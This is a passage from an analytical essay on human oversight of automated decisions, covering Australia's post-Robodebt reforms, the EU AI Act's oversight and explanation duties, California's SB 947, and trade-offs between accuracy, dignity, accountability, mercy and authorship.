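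### Reform after Robodebt

The Australian government's best-known failure of automation, Robodebt, resembles Michigan's. From 2015 to 2019, the scheme took welfare recipients' annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year, and demanded money back from people whose fortnightly reports didn't match. A Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the scheme was unlawful and recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services.

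Australia still had no such framework in late 2026. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported in July that the government had asked the Attorney-General to lead work on one. Meanwhile, agencies kept automating. Since November 2025, a program called the Integrated Assessment Tool has classified how much funding older people get for care, using information that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override the program, even when it gave people whose health had worsened less support than before. A Senate inquiry heard that 834 people had asked for an internal review. The Senate then passed a bill to make the tool support the assessors' professional judgment, not replace it. According to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), the fix that followed applies only where a classification is "clearly incorrect".

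Another bill, on disability insurance, would let computer systems make "evaluative determinations", according to iTnews. The bill defines these to include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment and forming "a state of mind". The majority in *Pintarich* found no state of mind in Celantano, but under this bill software could legally form one. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill would automate decisions that ordinarily call for human judgment and make them harder to review.

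Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill on 7 September 2026. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automation, give people a right to fast review, and put a person who can override the system in charge of high-risk decisions. The entry on the parliamentary tracker OPAX, *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), shows no progress after that day.

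From 10 December 2026, federal agencies and larger companies must describe in their privacy policies the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make alone or substantially help to make, according to Carroll & O'Dea's *Is Software Helping Make Decisions About Your Customers Or Staff?* (2026). The Information Commissioner checked the websites of 23 agencies that the law allows to automate decisions, and IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that only four disclosed that they did so.

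These reforms would help people find mistakes and get them corrected, but they would do less to ensure human authorship of the decision. An assessor who can override the program has a corrective role, so if she never steps in, the program's classification stands without any official having chosen it.

### Why the public should make its own decisions

The philosophical claim is that members of the public, or people acting for them, should make the decisions a government takes in the public's name, even if a machine would decide as well or better. Its clearest defenders were writing about private contractors.

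In *The Case Against Privatization* (2013), the legal philosophers Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel argue that private prison guards cannot punish anyone in the state's name, even if they treat inmates exactly as public guards would. To act for the state, they say, an official must defer to the state's view of the public interest and belong to a practice in which politicians continue to guide how officials do their work. Chiara Cordelli adds in *The Privatized State* (2020) that public rules always have gaps, which whoever applies the rules must fill at their discretion. When a contractor fills them, she argues, a private judgment, however good, governs people who should answer only to rules made in the name of all.

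Applied to software, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. A public decision may bind people who disagree with it only if the public, or someone acting for the public, made it.
2. Acting for the public means deciding for reasons that one takes from its laws and purposes, under an authority that the public gave and can take back.
3. Software doesn't decide for reasons in this sense.
4. A decision that software alone has made is therefore not the public's decision, however good it is.

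The third premise is the weakest. A program follows its instructions more faithfully than most officials do, which looks like an extreme form of deference. Dorfman and Harel could reply that deferring requires the ability to withhold deference, which a thermostat lacks. That reply is convincing for the template that produced Pintarich's letter, but less convincing for current AI systems, which can interpret an instruction, weigh it against others and sometimes refuse it. Someone who thinks such a system acts for reasons would have to rely instead on the first premise and argue that the system is not a member of the public and nobody has validly authorised it to act for one.

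### A decision that nobody in the city made

A hypothetical housing office shows how authorship differs from the other purposes of oversight. The law requires the office to give flats to the people in greatest need, and software chooses the recipients. The software gets applicants' circumstances right more often than the best official ever did. Every applicant receives a true account of the grounds for her place on the list, and an adviser who has studied the system can defend those grounds, although the adviser had no part in choosing them. If an allocation proves wrong, the head of the office must explain it to a tribunal and correct it, and he can lose his job over it.

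A man with a weak heart, who lives on the fourth floor of a building without a lift, learns that he comes after a family with a baby in a damp flat. The adviser tells him that the system ranks risks to small children above risks to old people, a choice on which many reasonable people disagree. He asks who in the city made that choice. Nobody did, because the law left the matter open, the office never discussed it, and the software derived the ranking from data.

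He can complain that he is living under a priority that no one in his city adopted, even though the decision was accurate, someone gave him reasons and someone will answer for mistakes. If the council voted for the same priority tomorrow, he would still be on the fourth floor, but because of a priority the city had chosen.

Some arguments associated with authorship don't apply to this case. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), uses "algocracy" for government by algorithm, and worries that it would limit people's participation in public decisions and their ability to understand them. The housing office has dealt with only the worry about understanding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Legitimacy* (2022), Ludvig Beckman, Jonas Hultin Rosenberg and Karim Jebari start from a theory that an official decision is legitimate only if it serves the democratic lawmaker's ends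 and rests on publicly accessible reasons that fit those ends. They argue that machine learning fails these conditions because statistical operations, which are opaque in several ways, determine the result. Much of their argument is about justification and would weaken if the software became easy to explain. The requirement that the reasons fit the lawmaker's ends would remain, but in the housing case the lawmaker had no view about babies and weak hearts for the reasons to fit.

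### What if the software governs better?

Instrumentalists judge institutions by their results. The philosopher Richard Arneson argues in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004) that nobody has a basic right to a share of power over other people, and that power should go to whoever will use it to produce the best outcomes over time. Defenders of authorship must accept that if the software's priorities prevented more deaths than the council's would, the council would owe the bereaved the kind of explanation that the benefits office owed the people it wrongly cut off.

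They can say that the objection assumes an agreed measure of results. Counting deaths favours one ranking and counting years of life lost favours another, so someone has to choose between them. Arneson could answer that one measure may be correct whoever chooses it. Even so, people in the city will go on disagreeing about which one it is, and letting a machine choose takes away a decision they had a claim to make themselves. On this view, authorship matters most when reasonable people disagree about aims, and very little when the dispute is over what a payslip shows.

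Henrik Skaug Sætra goes further in *A Shallow Defence of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). He imagines AI that forms policy better than politicians do, and considers objections based on participation, legitimacy, the amorality of machines, transparency and accountability. He concludes that none of them rules out such a government, provided that people keep control of society's direction and fundamental goals, and that there are mechanisms for control and backup.

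By setting this condition, he concedes a good deal to the other side. If authorship had no value, there would be no reason to reserve the fundamental goals for humans unless they chose goals better than machines do. The dispute is then about how much people must decide for themselves. "House those in greatest need" is a fundamental goal if anything is, and the whole city might vote for it, but the man on the fourth floor lost his place over a detail.

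### Authors of the rules

The most practical defence of automation is that automated decisions still have human authors, because people write the rules. When Parliament sets an earnings limit and software applies it, the software makes no more of a choice than a pocket calculator does. On this account, an automated visa grant can be Australia's decision even though no officer saw the application, because people wrote the criteria that settled the case.

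This seems right, within limits. The person who wrote the rule must have had authority to make rules on that subject. If Parliament has told an official to consider each case on its merits, he can't fulfil that duty by writing a formula. According to iTnews' *Gov asked to explain automated decision plans in migration, biosecurity*, a parliamentary committee had a similar concern in those two areas, that a program could restrict a discretionary power "by inflexibly applying predetermined criteria". The power in Pintarich's case was also discretionary. The tax office may waive interest if special circumstances make that fair and reasonable, or if it is "otherwise appropriate", and no calculator can apply those words until somebody has decided what they require.

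The people who wrote the rules must also be able to revisit them. Baum and Laux argue that setting a system's limits in advance counts as human control only if people can inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits while it is in use. They treat a choice that nobody can revisit as just part of the design. They add that such control shapes the process rather than any single decision, so it is hard to say that the rule-makers authored each result unless the rule left nothing else to decide.

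### When the system learned its own rules

This defence is harder to sustain for a system that learned from data. Suppose the housing office trained its software on 40,000 past allocations. The officials who made them decided about one family at a time, and none chose the overall pattern that the software learned, though one could still say they authored it. They might reject parts of it. If people who lived far from the office had often missed appointments and lost their places, the software could learn to rank distant applicants lower, which no official intended.

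Alternatively, the council could give the software a target, such as reducing hospital admissions among applicants, and let it find the ranking that best meets it. The council is then the author of the target, but it is the author of the ranking only in the way that a legislature would be if it enacted "whatever the consultant recommends". Nobody chooses the ranking, which makes this different from a legislature delegating to an agency. Agencies write many rules that elected politicians never see, but somebody at the agency chooses them.

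Members of parliament vote for bills of several hundred pages that they haven't read, so defenders of learned systems can reply that human laws don't meet this standard either. But opponents can read a bill aloud, and a member who dislikes clause 40 can move to delete it. A learned system can allow similar scrutiny if people can write its rule in a readable form. For example, the council could debate a points table with twelve criteria and strike out the criterion of distance from the office, even if a computer had found the points.

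If the model is too complicated to print, the council could do a weaker version of this. It could look at two hundred pairs of applicants, see whom the model puts first in each, and vote on whether to accept the pattern. If it accepted, it would become the author of the priorities those pairs revealed, such as babies before weak hearts. It would not have adopted whatever the model does with combinations of circumstances absent from the pairs.

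### Institutions that need people

Another argument for keeping humans in public decisions is that governments may become less responsive to people they no longer need. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that states, economies and cultures serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and fight its wars, so it has to keep them reasonably willing. Officials can also object, delay, leak documents or resign. If AI gradually takes over this work, the state loses those reasons to be responsive, and voting may not be enough to replace them. This can happen without any AI seizing power, if each office replaces people with AI wherever that looks efficient.

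This is an instrumental argument, so evidence about how institutions treat people could defeat it, and some of that evidence is discouraging. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer who worked on Robodebt, told the Royal Commission that she had warned her superiors about the scheme in 2017, but it continued for more than two years. Many cruel governments have also found staff easily. But Kulveit and colleagues are comparing what a state can do when it has to persuade thousands of people with what it can do when it has to persuade none, so their argument doesn't need every official to be a safeguard.

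The argument also supports a different arrangement from the one authorship requires. If the council voted on the points table, the housing software's decisions would become the city's own, and the city could then dismiss all its housing officers. That would satisfy Cordelli, at least if the table left no gaps to fill, but it would alarm Kulveit. Conversely, an office full of people whose cooperation the city needs could still carry out priorities nobody had chosen.

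### Who adopted it, and for what reasons

The test for authorship is whether an authorised human adopted the decision, or the rule that fixes it, for reasons of their own.

An official's authority comes from law, not from the official's beliefs. Celantano had the authority to waive all of Pintarich's interest, although he thought he didn't. He failed the test because he never adopted the waiver. To adopt something, a person must know roughly what it is and be able to reject it, and Celantano didn't know the letter contained the sentence about interest. The person in Kerr's example who dictates a letter carelessly would fail too. This doesn't justify letting the tax office keep the money, because whether the state must honour a promise is a separate question from whether a human wrote it.

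A rule fixes a decision if it leaves nothing to choose once the facts are known. An earnings limit does this, but a criterion like "greatest need" still requires a choice. Someone with authority has to make that choice, either in the individual case or by adopting a more detailed rule.

An official can decide for a reason of her own even if that reason is not personal or original. She does so when she stops a payment because the law sets a limit and she accepts the law as her reason for acting. She does not when she approves because her manager questions every refusal. The hard case is an official who approves because the software is usually right, which is a reason to trust the software but not a reason for this particular decision. In effect, she is following a rule that the software's answer stands. The decision then has a human author only if someone with the authority to make that rule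 has adopted it, knowing what priorities it would introduce.

A benefits official who ignores the software easily passes the test, even if they make more mistakes than the software would, because the test doesn't require the decision to be good.

An auditor could apply the test by picking a decision and looking for the point at which a person could have chosen otherwise. In the housing office, she would take the priority that put the baby first and ask for the minutes of the meeting that adopted it. She could also question the people who were there, without showing them the software's ranking, to see whether they knew what they had voted for. She would also have to check the date of the vote, because the software may have changed its rules since then, a problem that France's Constitutional Council saw in algorithms that revise their own rules. If the housing software retrains itself every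 month, a vote in January adopted only the January rankings, and by June the man on the fourth floor may be waiting because of a priority that the people who voted have never seen.

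## The EU AI Act and California's SB 947: laws that mix purposes

Legislators seldom write an oversight rule for only one purpose. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 947, an employment law, both set out in some detail what human oversight must involve, and different clauses serve different purposes.

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and public administration. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. If the benefits office bought a model that gave claimants fraud scores, the vendor would be the provider and the office the deployer. The Act probably wouldn't cover software that only compared two earnings figures, because its definition of AI excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote.

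The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that amendments had postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and the later one is for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. (These amendments are separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR, which are still under negotiation.)

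### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The stated aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and cybersecurity. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

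Article 14(4) lists what the overseer must be able to do. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation.

| Provision | What it requires | Purpose it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 14(4)(a) | The overseer can understand the system's capacities and limits and detect malfunctions | Error correction |
| 14(4)(b) | The overseer can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output | Error correction |
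| 14(4)(c) | The overseer can interpret the output correctly | Error correction, with some help for justification |
| 14(4)(d) | The overseer can disregard, override or reverse the output | Error correction and equity |
| 14(4)(e) | The overseer can bring the system to a safe stop | Error correction |
| 14(5) | Two people verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it | Error correction |
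| 26 | The deployer gives the job to people with competence, training, authority and support | Error correction and accountability |
| 26 | The deployer tells people that it uses the system in decisions about them | Justification |
| 86 | The deployer explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Justification |

Article 14(4) concerns what the people overseeing a system are able to do, so the vendor doesn't breach it if an official could override a wrong score but never looks at the scores.

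Article 86 improves on the GDPR by covering significant decisions that a deployer makes "on the basis of" a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. A loan applicant would therefore still be entitled to an explanation if a loan officer had considered her file carefully. But she must believe that the decision harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights, and Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

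The reference to fundamental rights gives oversight a purpose beyond accuracy. Article 1 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity, so treating a claimant as a data record is arguably one of the risks that oversight should reduce. Yet the abilities in Article 14(4), such as understanding the software, have little to do with the claimant, and the overseer doesn't have to hear from her.

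Crootof and colleagues, writing in 2023 before the Act was final, criticised it for applying a product-safety framework to dignitary harms. Product-safety rules work well for a chainsaw because the manufacturer can test the guard before selling the saw, and the same guard will protect the next customer. Whether a benefits office treats a claimant with respect depends on what its staff do when she phones, and the vendor can't build that into the software. Article 26 does apply to the office, but it requires a competent overseer, and the former auditor who never speaks to anyone could meet that requirement.

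### Two people and a face match

Article 14(5) covers systems that identify people at a distance, such as cameras that match faces in a street against a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Suppose the system produces 100 false matches and each checker wrongly confirms 20% of them. One checker would let 20 through. Two checkers whose mistakes were independent would let through 100 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 4. If the second always agreed with the first, the number would still be 20. Two people looking at the same blurred photograph will probably make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure is likely to be between 4 and 20. Adding a second checker also means that more correct matches are rejected. If each checker independently rejects 5% of them, the pair will reject 1 − 0.95²,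 or nearly 10%.

The two people verify only the identification. They may agree that the man on camera is the man on the list without either considering whether the police should stop him. EU or national law can also lift the requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the uses where a false match could do the most harm.

### A gate under one law and a switch under another

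Baum and Laux argue that the GDPR and the AI Act give humans different roles. They read the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR as calling for a gate, where a human must approve the decision, and Article 14 of the AI Act as calling for a switch, where a human must be prepared and able to intervene.

The benefits office could therefore comply with one law and break the other. Suppose its software stops payments automatically while a well-trained official watches for mistakes. His supervision might satisfy Article 14. But when he doesn't intervene, the software has made the decision alone, and the office would need one of the exceptions in Article 22. If the office instead had him approve every decision, he could satisfy the wording of Article 22 just by pressing a button. That would fall short of the regulators' guidelines, and it would not be oversight in Baum and Laux's sense.

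Their contrast doesn't fit all of Article 14. The two-person check is a gate, since nobody may act on the match without it. Article 14(4)(b) also mentions systems that give people recommendations for their decisions, so its drafters evidently expected some overseers to make decisions too. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles, but the roles can conflict. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) gives the example of a human resources manager who must invite the best candidates to interview and also prevent unfairness. If she can only prevent unfairness by inviting someone who looks weaker on paper, she can't fully do both.

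### Four conditions for an effective overseer

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions for an overseer who is supposed to reduce risk. The first three are causal power, epistemic access and self-control, which are roughly the power, knowledge and freedom to act. An overseer lacks causal power if the stop button is broken or the organisation ignores her override. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may lack self-control if the job is so dull that no normal person could keep paying attention. The fourth condition is fitting intentions, which means that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and still overrule the software whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

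On this account, someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk, and an effective overseer must also have fitting intentions. Each condition can be met to different degrees, and the degree needed depends on the context.

The conditions cover error correction well. They also cover accountability in the sense of moral blame, but not in the sense of having to answer to someone, because an overseer could meet all four even if no one had the power to question her. Having to answer to someone can even make her less effective. Sterz and colleagues suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand if she doubts she can explain herself.

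They see no inherent conflict between their account and other objectives, such as accountability and human autonomy. That may be right, but the four conditions don't require an overseer to give reasons, give anyone a hearing or follow priorities that someone in government has adopted. Justification, dignity and authorship therefore need further conditions. The four conditions cover equity only if the risks that oversight is meant to reduce include bad results from a rule that the software applied correctly.

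Article 14(4) covers epistemic access and causal power, and its clause on over-reliance may help a little with self-control, but it doesn't address intentions. Article 26 requires deployers to support their overseers. That might rule out a target like NaviHealth's, which gave staff a reason to side with the software, but the article doesn't mention targets.

An experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026) suggests that having a meaningful choice also affects how overseers see their role. Participants without one felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than those with one. The paper recommends that designers give overseers understanding and influence if the goal is to prevent ethically undesirable outcomes, but suggests that both may matter less if the goal is better performance. The claim about performance is doubtful when overseers are supposed to improve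 it by catching mistakes, because they need both to do so.

### California's SB 947

California state senator Jerry McNerney wrote both SB 947 and an earlier bill, SB 7, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in October 2025. Newsom shared McNerney's concerns but thought SB 7's rules overly broad, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). He signed the narrower SB 947 on 30 September 2026, and it applies from 1 July 2027. *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from McNerney's office, described SB 947 as the first such law in the United States.

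McNerney gave his reasons in a June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026). He wanted to prevent machines from "unjustly or illegally" affecting workers' livelihoods, which is mostly about error correction. He also wanted AI to remain "a tool controlled by humans", which resembles authorship, although the law covers private employers as well as public ones.

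The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers from relying solely on an automated decision system when they discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that "primarily relies" on the system's output must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data the system collected or used, or other relevant information such as supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, which "may include relevant online customer reviews".

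The committee's analysis describes a company whose AI cameras penalised delivery drivers when other cars cut them off. If such a company dismissed a driver because its cameras recorded twelve incidents of dangerous braking, one reviewer might count twelve incidents in the log and corroborate the decision. Another might watch the footage and see other cars swerving in front of the van. The law seems to allow either review, because both use data that the system collected. But the first reviewer would repeat the software's mistake, as a Michigan examiner would by averaging the same wages again.

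The June version was stricter, requiring an "independent investigation" by a human reviewer. That would have made it harder to defend a recount of the log. The final text does let the second reviewer stop the employer from using the output to discipline or dismiss the driver if she concludes that the output is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer can still dismiss him on other grounds.

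The law doesn't require the reviewer to speak to the driver. When the driver learns of the decision, he must also receive a written notice that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated its output. The notice must give contact details for a person who can tell him more, but that person need not be the reviewer or have any power to reconsider the decision. He may also request a "meaningful, objective description" of his own data that the system used. Under the June version, he could have obtained a copy of the data, the system's output and any other supporting information the employer had used. With only a description, he might learn that the system used his braking record without finding out that the reviewer relied on the same record.

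The June version also expressly covered independent contractors and the deactivation of their accounts. The final requirements refer to employees, so they probably don't cover a driver who works through an app as a contractor.

SB 947 holds the employer accountable. The Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can enforce the law, and each violation carries a $500 civil penalty. A careful review could cost more than that, so the possibility of punitive damages may matter more. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators removed a clause letting workers sue for damages themselves.

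Once someone has shown that an employer used an automated system in the decision, the employer must prove that it didn't primarily rely on the system or that it followed the rules. This is sensible, because it's hard to prove what a manager was thinking. But an employer that believes, or claims to believe, that it relied mainly on the manager won't send a notice, so the driver may never learn that software was involved.

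### What an inspector could check

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with more thorough empirical tests as ways to check compliance with Article 14. An inspector using the simpler method, a checklist, would confirm that the system has a stop button and that the overseer has been trained and told about the tendency to trust software too much. An office could pass this check even if its overseer approved ninety files without reading them.

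In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs and overrode the ones they should have. The data could help determine whether review reduces errors. But testing requires expertise and money, the results may not apply to another office, and it is unclear how often to repeat the test after software updates or staff changes. Some requirements are also hard to measure, such as whether an overseer "remains aware" of her own bias. Researchers may also disagree about which outputs the overseer should have stopped, because fairness has several definitions that no system can satisfy at once.

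Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist first, then an empirical test if the answers are unclear. They warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if a company can justify it afterwards. In 2025, European and international standards bodies were still drafting such standards. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who oversees a system and how. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, the record would include the senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, the safety officer who watches for declining performance, and the time available for review. An inspector could compare that time with the logs, which Article 26 requires deployers to keep for at least six months.

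Even a good test of this kind would mostly measure error correction. Article 86 lets an inspector examine justification too, by sampling explanations and checking them against what drove the decisions. She would have much less evidence about dignity, since neither article requires the office to listen to anybody. She could not assess mercy or authorship at all. She could find out who oversees the fraud model, but the Act doesn't require anyone to have chosen the priorities the model applies.

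In California, an inspector could start with the notice, in which the employer has stated that a human corroborated the output. She could ask who the reviewer was, which files they opened, how long they spent and how often they had refused to corroborate a decision. The law doesn't expressly require employers to keep these records, though the burden of proof gives them a reason to. If the records showed that the reviewer had only recounted the twelve braking incidents, the employer could reply that the law permits corroboration from the system's own data. The inspector would also have no violation to report if the records showed that nobody had asked the driver what happened.

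## The cases compared: which test for which purpose, and where purposes conflict

The author of California's SB 947 wanted to protect workers from unjust decisions, yet a reviewer may be able to comply with it by counting the same twelve braking incidents as the software. A law that named its purpose could come with a test that this reviewer would fail. The cases suggest a different test for each purpose:

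| Purpose | What the reviewer must know | What they must be able to do | When they must act | Evidence of success | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Facts from outside the system, such as payslips | Change the result | Before the harm, or soon enough to undo it | Fresh decisions on a random sample show fewer errors with the reviewer than without | A Michigan investigator applies the same faulty rule as the software |
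| Justification | The grounds actually used, and why they count | Defend those grounds to the person affected | In time for the person to contest the decision | The result changes when someone reruns the system without the stated ground | A loan officer knows only that 88 is less than 90 |
| Dignity | What the person says about their own case | Answer it, and change the result or reach someone who can | Before the decision, or within days in an emergency | Someone answered the person's best point | Uber tells a driver that its decision is final without asking for his side |
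| Accountability | The full file | Refuse without risking their job, and explain the decision to a body that can impose consequences | At the decision, and again when questioned | Sanctions reach whoever caused the wrong decision | A Cigna doctor signs a denial in 1.2 seconds |
| Equity | The unusual fact, and what the rule is for | Depart from the rule | Before the decision takes effect | Paired files get different results only when a relevant fact differs | Woodson gets the same automatic sentence as the man who fired the gun |
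| Mercy | What has happened to the person since, and whether they have changed | Waive part of a penalty they deserve | Any time after it is clear what they deserve | Some people receive it, for stated reasons, and not mainly those with good lawyers | It depends on which judge was free that day |
| Authorship | Roughly what the decision or rule will do | Reject it | Before the decision, or when adopting the rule and whenever it changes | Records show when an authorised person could have chosen otherwise | Housing software puts babies before weak hearts, and nobody in the city chose that |

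Killing requires a stricter test than the one in the dignity row, because the man on the bridge can't give his side. The officer must know what makes him a target at that moment, have time to doubt it, and keep the weapon from firing until she decides.

### A thousand hours of review

Suppose the benefits office's software proposes to stop 10,000 people's payments next year, and the office has 1,000 hours for review. It could spend six minutes on every case. Or it could have the software flag the 500 least certain cases, spend two hours on each, and let the other 9,500 go through without review.

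Say 500 of the 10,000 proposals are wrong. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each proposal catches 40% of the wrong ones and overturns 1% of the right ones. That fixes 200 errors and adds 95, leaving 395. Under the other plan, 200 of the 500 flagged cases are wrong. A reviewer who spends two hours on each flagged case catches 90% of the wrong ones and overturns 2% of the 300 right ones. That fixes 180 errors and adds 6, leaving 326, of which 300 are in files that nobody opened.

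The two-hour plan leaves fewer errors, but the six-minute plan saves 20 more people from wrongly losing a payment. If wrongly stopping a payment is *w* times as bad as wrongly continuing one, the six-minute plan is worth 200*w* − 95 and the two-hour plan 180*w* − 6, so the six-minute plan is better when *w* is above 4.45. The six-minute plan also leaves fewer errors if the flags are poor at identifying them. With only 100 errors among the flagged cases, the two-hour plan would leave 418 errors.

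| Purpose | Six minutes for every case | Two hours for 500 cases | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error correction | 395 errors left | 326 errors left | Two hours, if *w* is below 4.45 |
| Justification | A reviewer has seen the grounds in every case | 500 people can get a full answer, and the rest get what the software prints | Six minutes for an earnings limit, two hours for an opaque fraud score |
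| Dignity | Time to read a letter but not for a conversation | 500 proper hearings and 9,500 people unheard | Two hours, for the people it reaches |
| Accountability | A named official for every case, with too little time to answer for many of them | Officials can answer for 500 cases, and a director must answer for the rest | Two hours |
| Equity | A brief look at every file | A thorough look at the cases the software doubts | Six minutes |
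| Mercy | Everyone gets the same slim chance | A real chance for people whom the software happened to flag | Neither |
| Authorship | An official can adopt or reject each decision | The software alone settles 9,500 cases | Six minutes, unless someone with authority adopted the rule |

The six-minute plan does better on equity because the software flags cases where its confidence is low. Its confidence is high for the woman who covered a sick colleague's shifts, since she did exceed the limit. Six minutes is 300 times as long as Cigna's doctors took, and might be enough to find the line in her letter that mentions the shifts.

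### Accuracy against dignity and accountability

Giving people a hearing can make decisions less accurate. Suppose Uber's software flags 100 drivers for fraud and 80 of them are guilty. Deactivating them all would be wrong in 20 cases. If a reviewer phones every driver and clears 15 of the 20 innocent ones, but also believes 20 of the guilty ones, she gets 25 cases wrong.

The best way to reduce this conflict is to require the reviewer to answer every driver's point, but to clear a driver only if checkable evidence supports it, such as a record of a road closure. If 12 of the innocent drivers can point to such a record and only 2 guilty drivers can, she gets 10 cases wrong, clearing 2 guilty drivers and failing to clear 8 innocent ones. Those 8 still lose their accounts, but someone has considered what they said. Nothing similar will work for the drone that hunts soldiers while its radio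 is jammed, because the army has to give up either the attack or the human decision.

Accountability can reduce accuracy if fear of blame makes reviewers defer to the software. NaviHealth's targets could have this effect, as could requiring a report after every override. An office can try to make agreeing with the software as risky as overriding it, for example by sampling equal numbers of both decisions and requiring the reviewer to explain them. It should judge her on what she could have known and done, so that she isn't punished for a reasonable decision that turns out badly. The people who set her targets should answer for the pattern of decisions that results. These measures won't remove the fear entirely, because a newspaper is more likely to report one fraudster she let off than a hundred claimants she rightly believed.

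### Reasons against accuracy

A bank may have to choose between a points table that any applicant can follow and a model that predicts defaults better but nobody can explain. The difference in accuracy depends on the data, so the bank should measure it before claiming that it would lose too much accuracy by giving reasons. If the table is wrong about 400 applicants in 10,000 and the model about 390, the bank has a weak case for the model. If the model is wrong about only 200, rejected applicants might reasonably prefer fewer mistakes to clearer explanations.

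Explanations can also make a reviewer worse at her job by raising her trust in a faulty system. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites research in which seeing how a model worked made people less able to spot its errors. The applicant still needs the explanation, so withholding it from everyone would not solve the problem.

It might help if the reviewer recorded a provisional decision from the file before she saw the score or the reasons for it, so that she had her own view to compare with the explanation. Green says that deciding first can improve how people use algorithms. But this takes longer than glancing at a score and might not fit into the six-minute plan.

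### Mercy against equal treatment

The woman whose son drowned might get two years from one judge and three from the next. A court could reduce the difference by giving both judges a guideline or a risk score, but this might also make them less merciful. In simulated sentencing and bail decisions that Green cites, seeing a risk assessment led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what can be counted, and that this changes the nature of the decision. A score that predicts reoffending won't include the death of the woman's son, so a judge who concentrates on the score may give his death less thought.

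The best compromise is to give everyone the same chance to be considered for mercy, without promising the same result. A single panel could consider every offender in a region, ask each one what has happened since the crime, and publish its reasons. The court's schedule would no longer determine whether the woman gets a year off. But the panel would not have attended her trial, and after fifty published decisions its lawyers would probably cite a standard reduction for bereavement.

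### Authorship against quality

If the housing software retrains itself every month, the office may have to choose between a ranking the council voted for and a better one. Suppose the software improves in February and the council next votes in June. For four months, the office must use either the worse ranking or one the council has not voted for.

Separating facts from priorities solves part of this. The council could let the software update its estimate of how likely a damp flat is to put a baby in hospital, but require a vote before changing how much a baby's risk counts relative to an old man's. Before each vote, the software could show councillors the likely effects of every option. They may still choose badly, and someone who values authorship has to accept some avoidable harm as a result, though the law can limit it by ruling out the worst options in advance.

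### Responsibility against explainability

In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) claim that there is also a trade-off between explaining a decision and assigning responsibility for it. They model the human as an "oracle", which in the theory of computation is an outside source that a program can consult. A question to the human is a "real query" if the possible answers lead to different sets of possible results.

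They distinguish three arrangements by the number of real queries:

- **Trivial monitoring:** The program makes no real queries. The human can stop it but can't otherwise affect the result.
- **Endpoint action:** The program makes one real query at the end, and the human's answer becomes the result.
- **Involved interaction:** The program makes more than one real query, possibly with no limit set in advance.

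A route planner, for example, could offer a driver one route to accept or reject, or let her choose from several. It could also ask when she is travelling, who is coming and what she needs to carry, and do more of the planning after each answer.

Each question reveals something about what the program is working on, so a long exchange replaces one large black box with several small ones. But each answer changes what the program does next, and each question may change how the human sees the case. If the result is wrong, even a complete log might not show whose contribution was to blame. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable.

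Suppose the benefits software asks an official fifteen questions before it stops a payment. The log would show whether the official considered the payslips, but it might not show whether a mistake came from the official's fourth answer or the software's ninth question. The trade-off is therefore plausible, but "unavoidable" seems too strong, because Chiodo and colleagues define the arrangements formally but argue for the trade-off informally. More questions also don't guarantee a better explanation. Asking whether a postcode is relevant reveals that the program might use it, but not how much it matters.

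Responsibility in the simpler arrangements can also be less clear than it looks. Chiodo and colleagues themselves warn against making a scapegoat of a person in the position of NaviHealth's medical director, to whom Frances Walter's denial could easily be traced.

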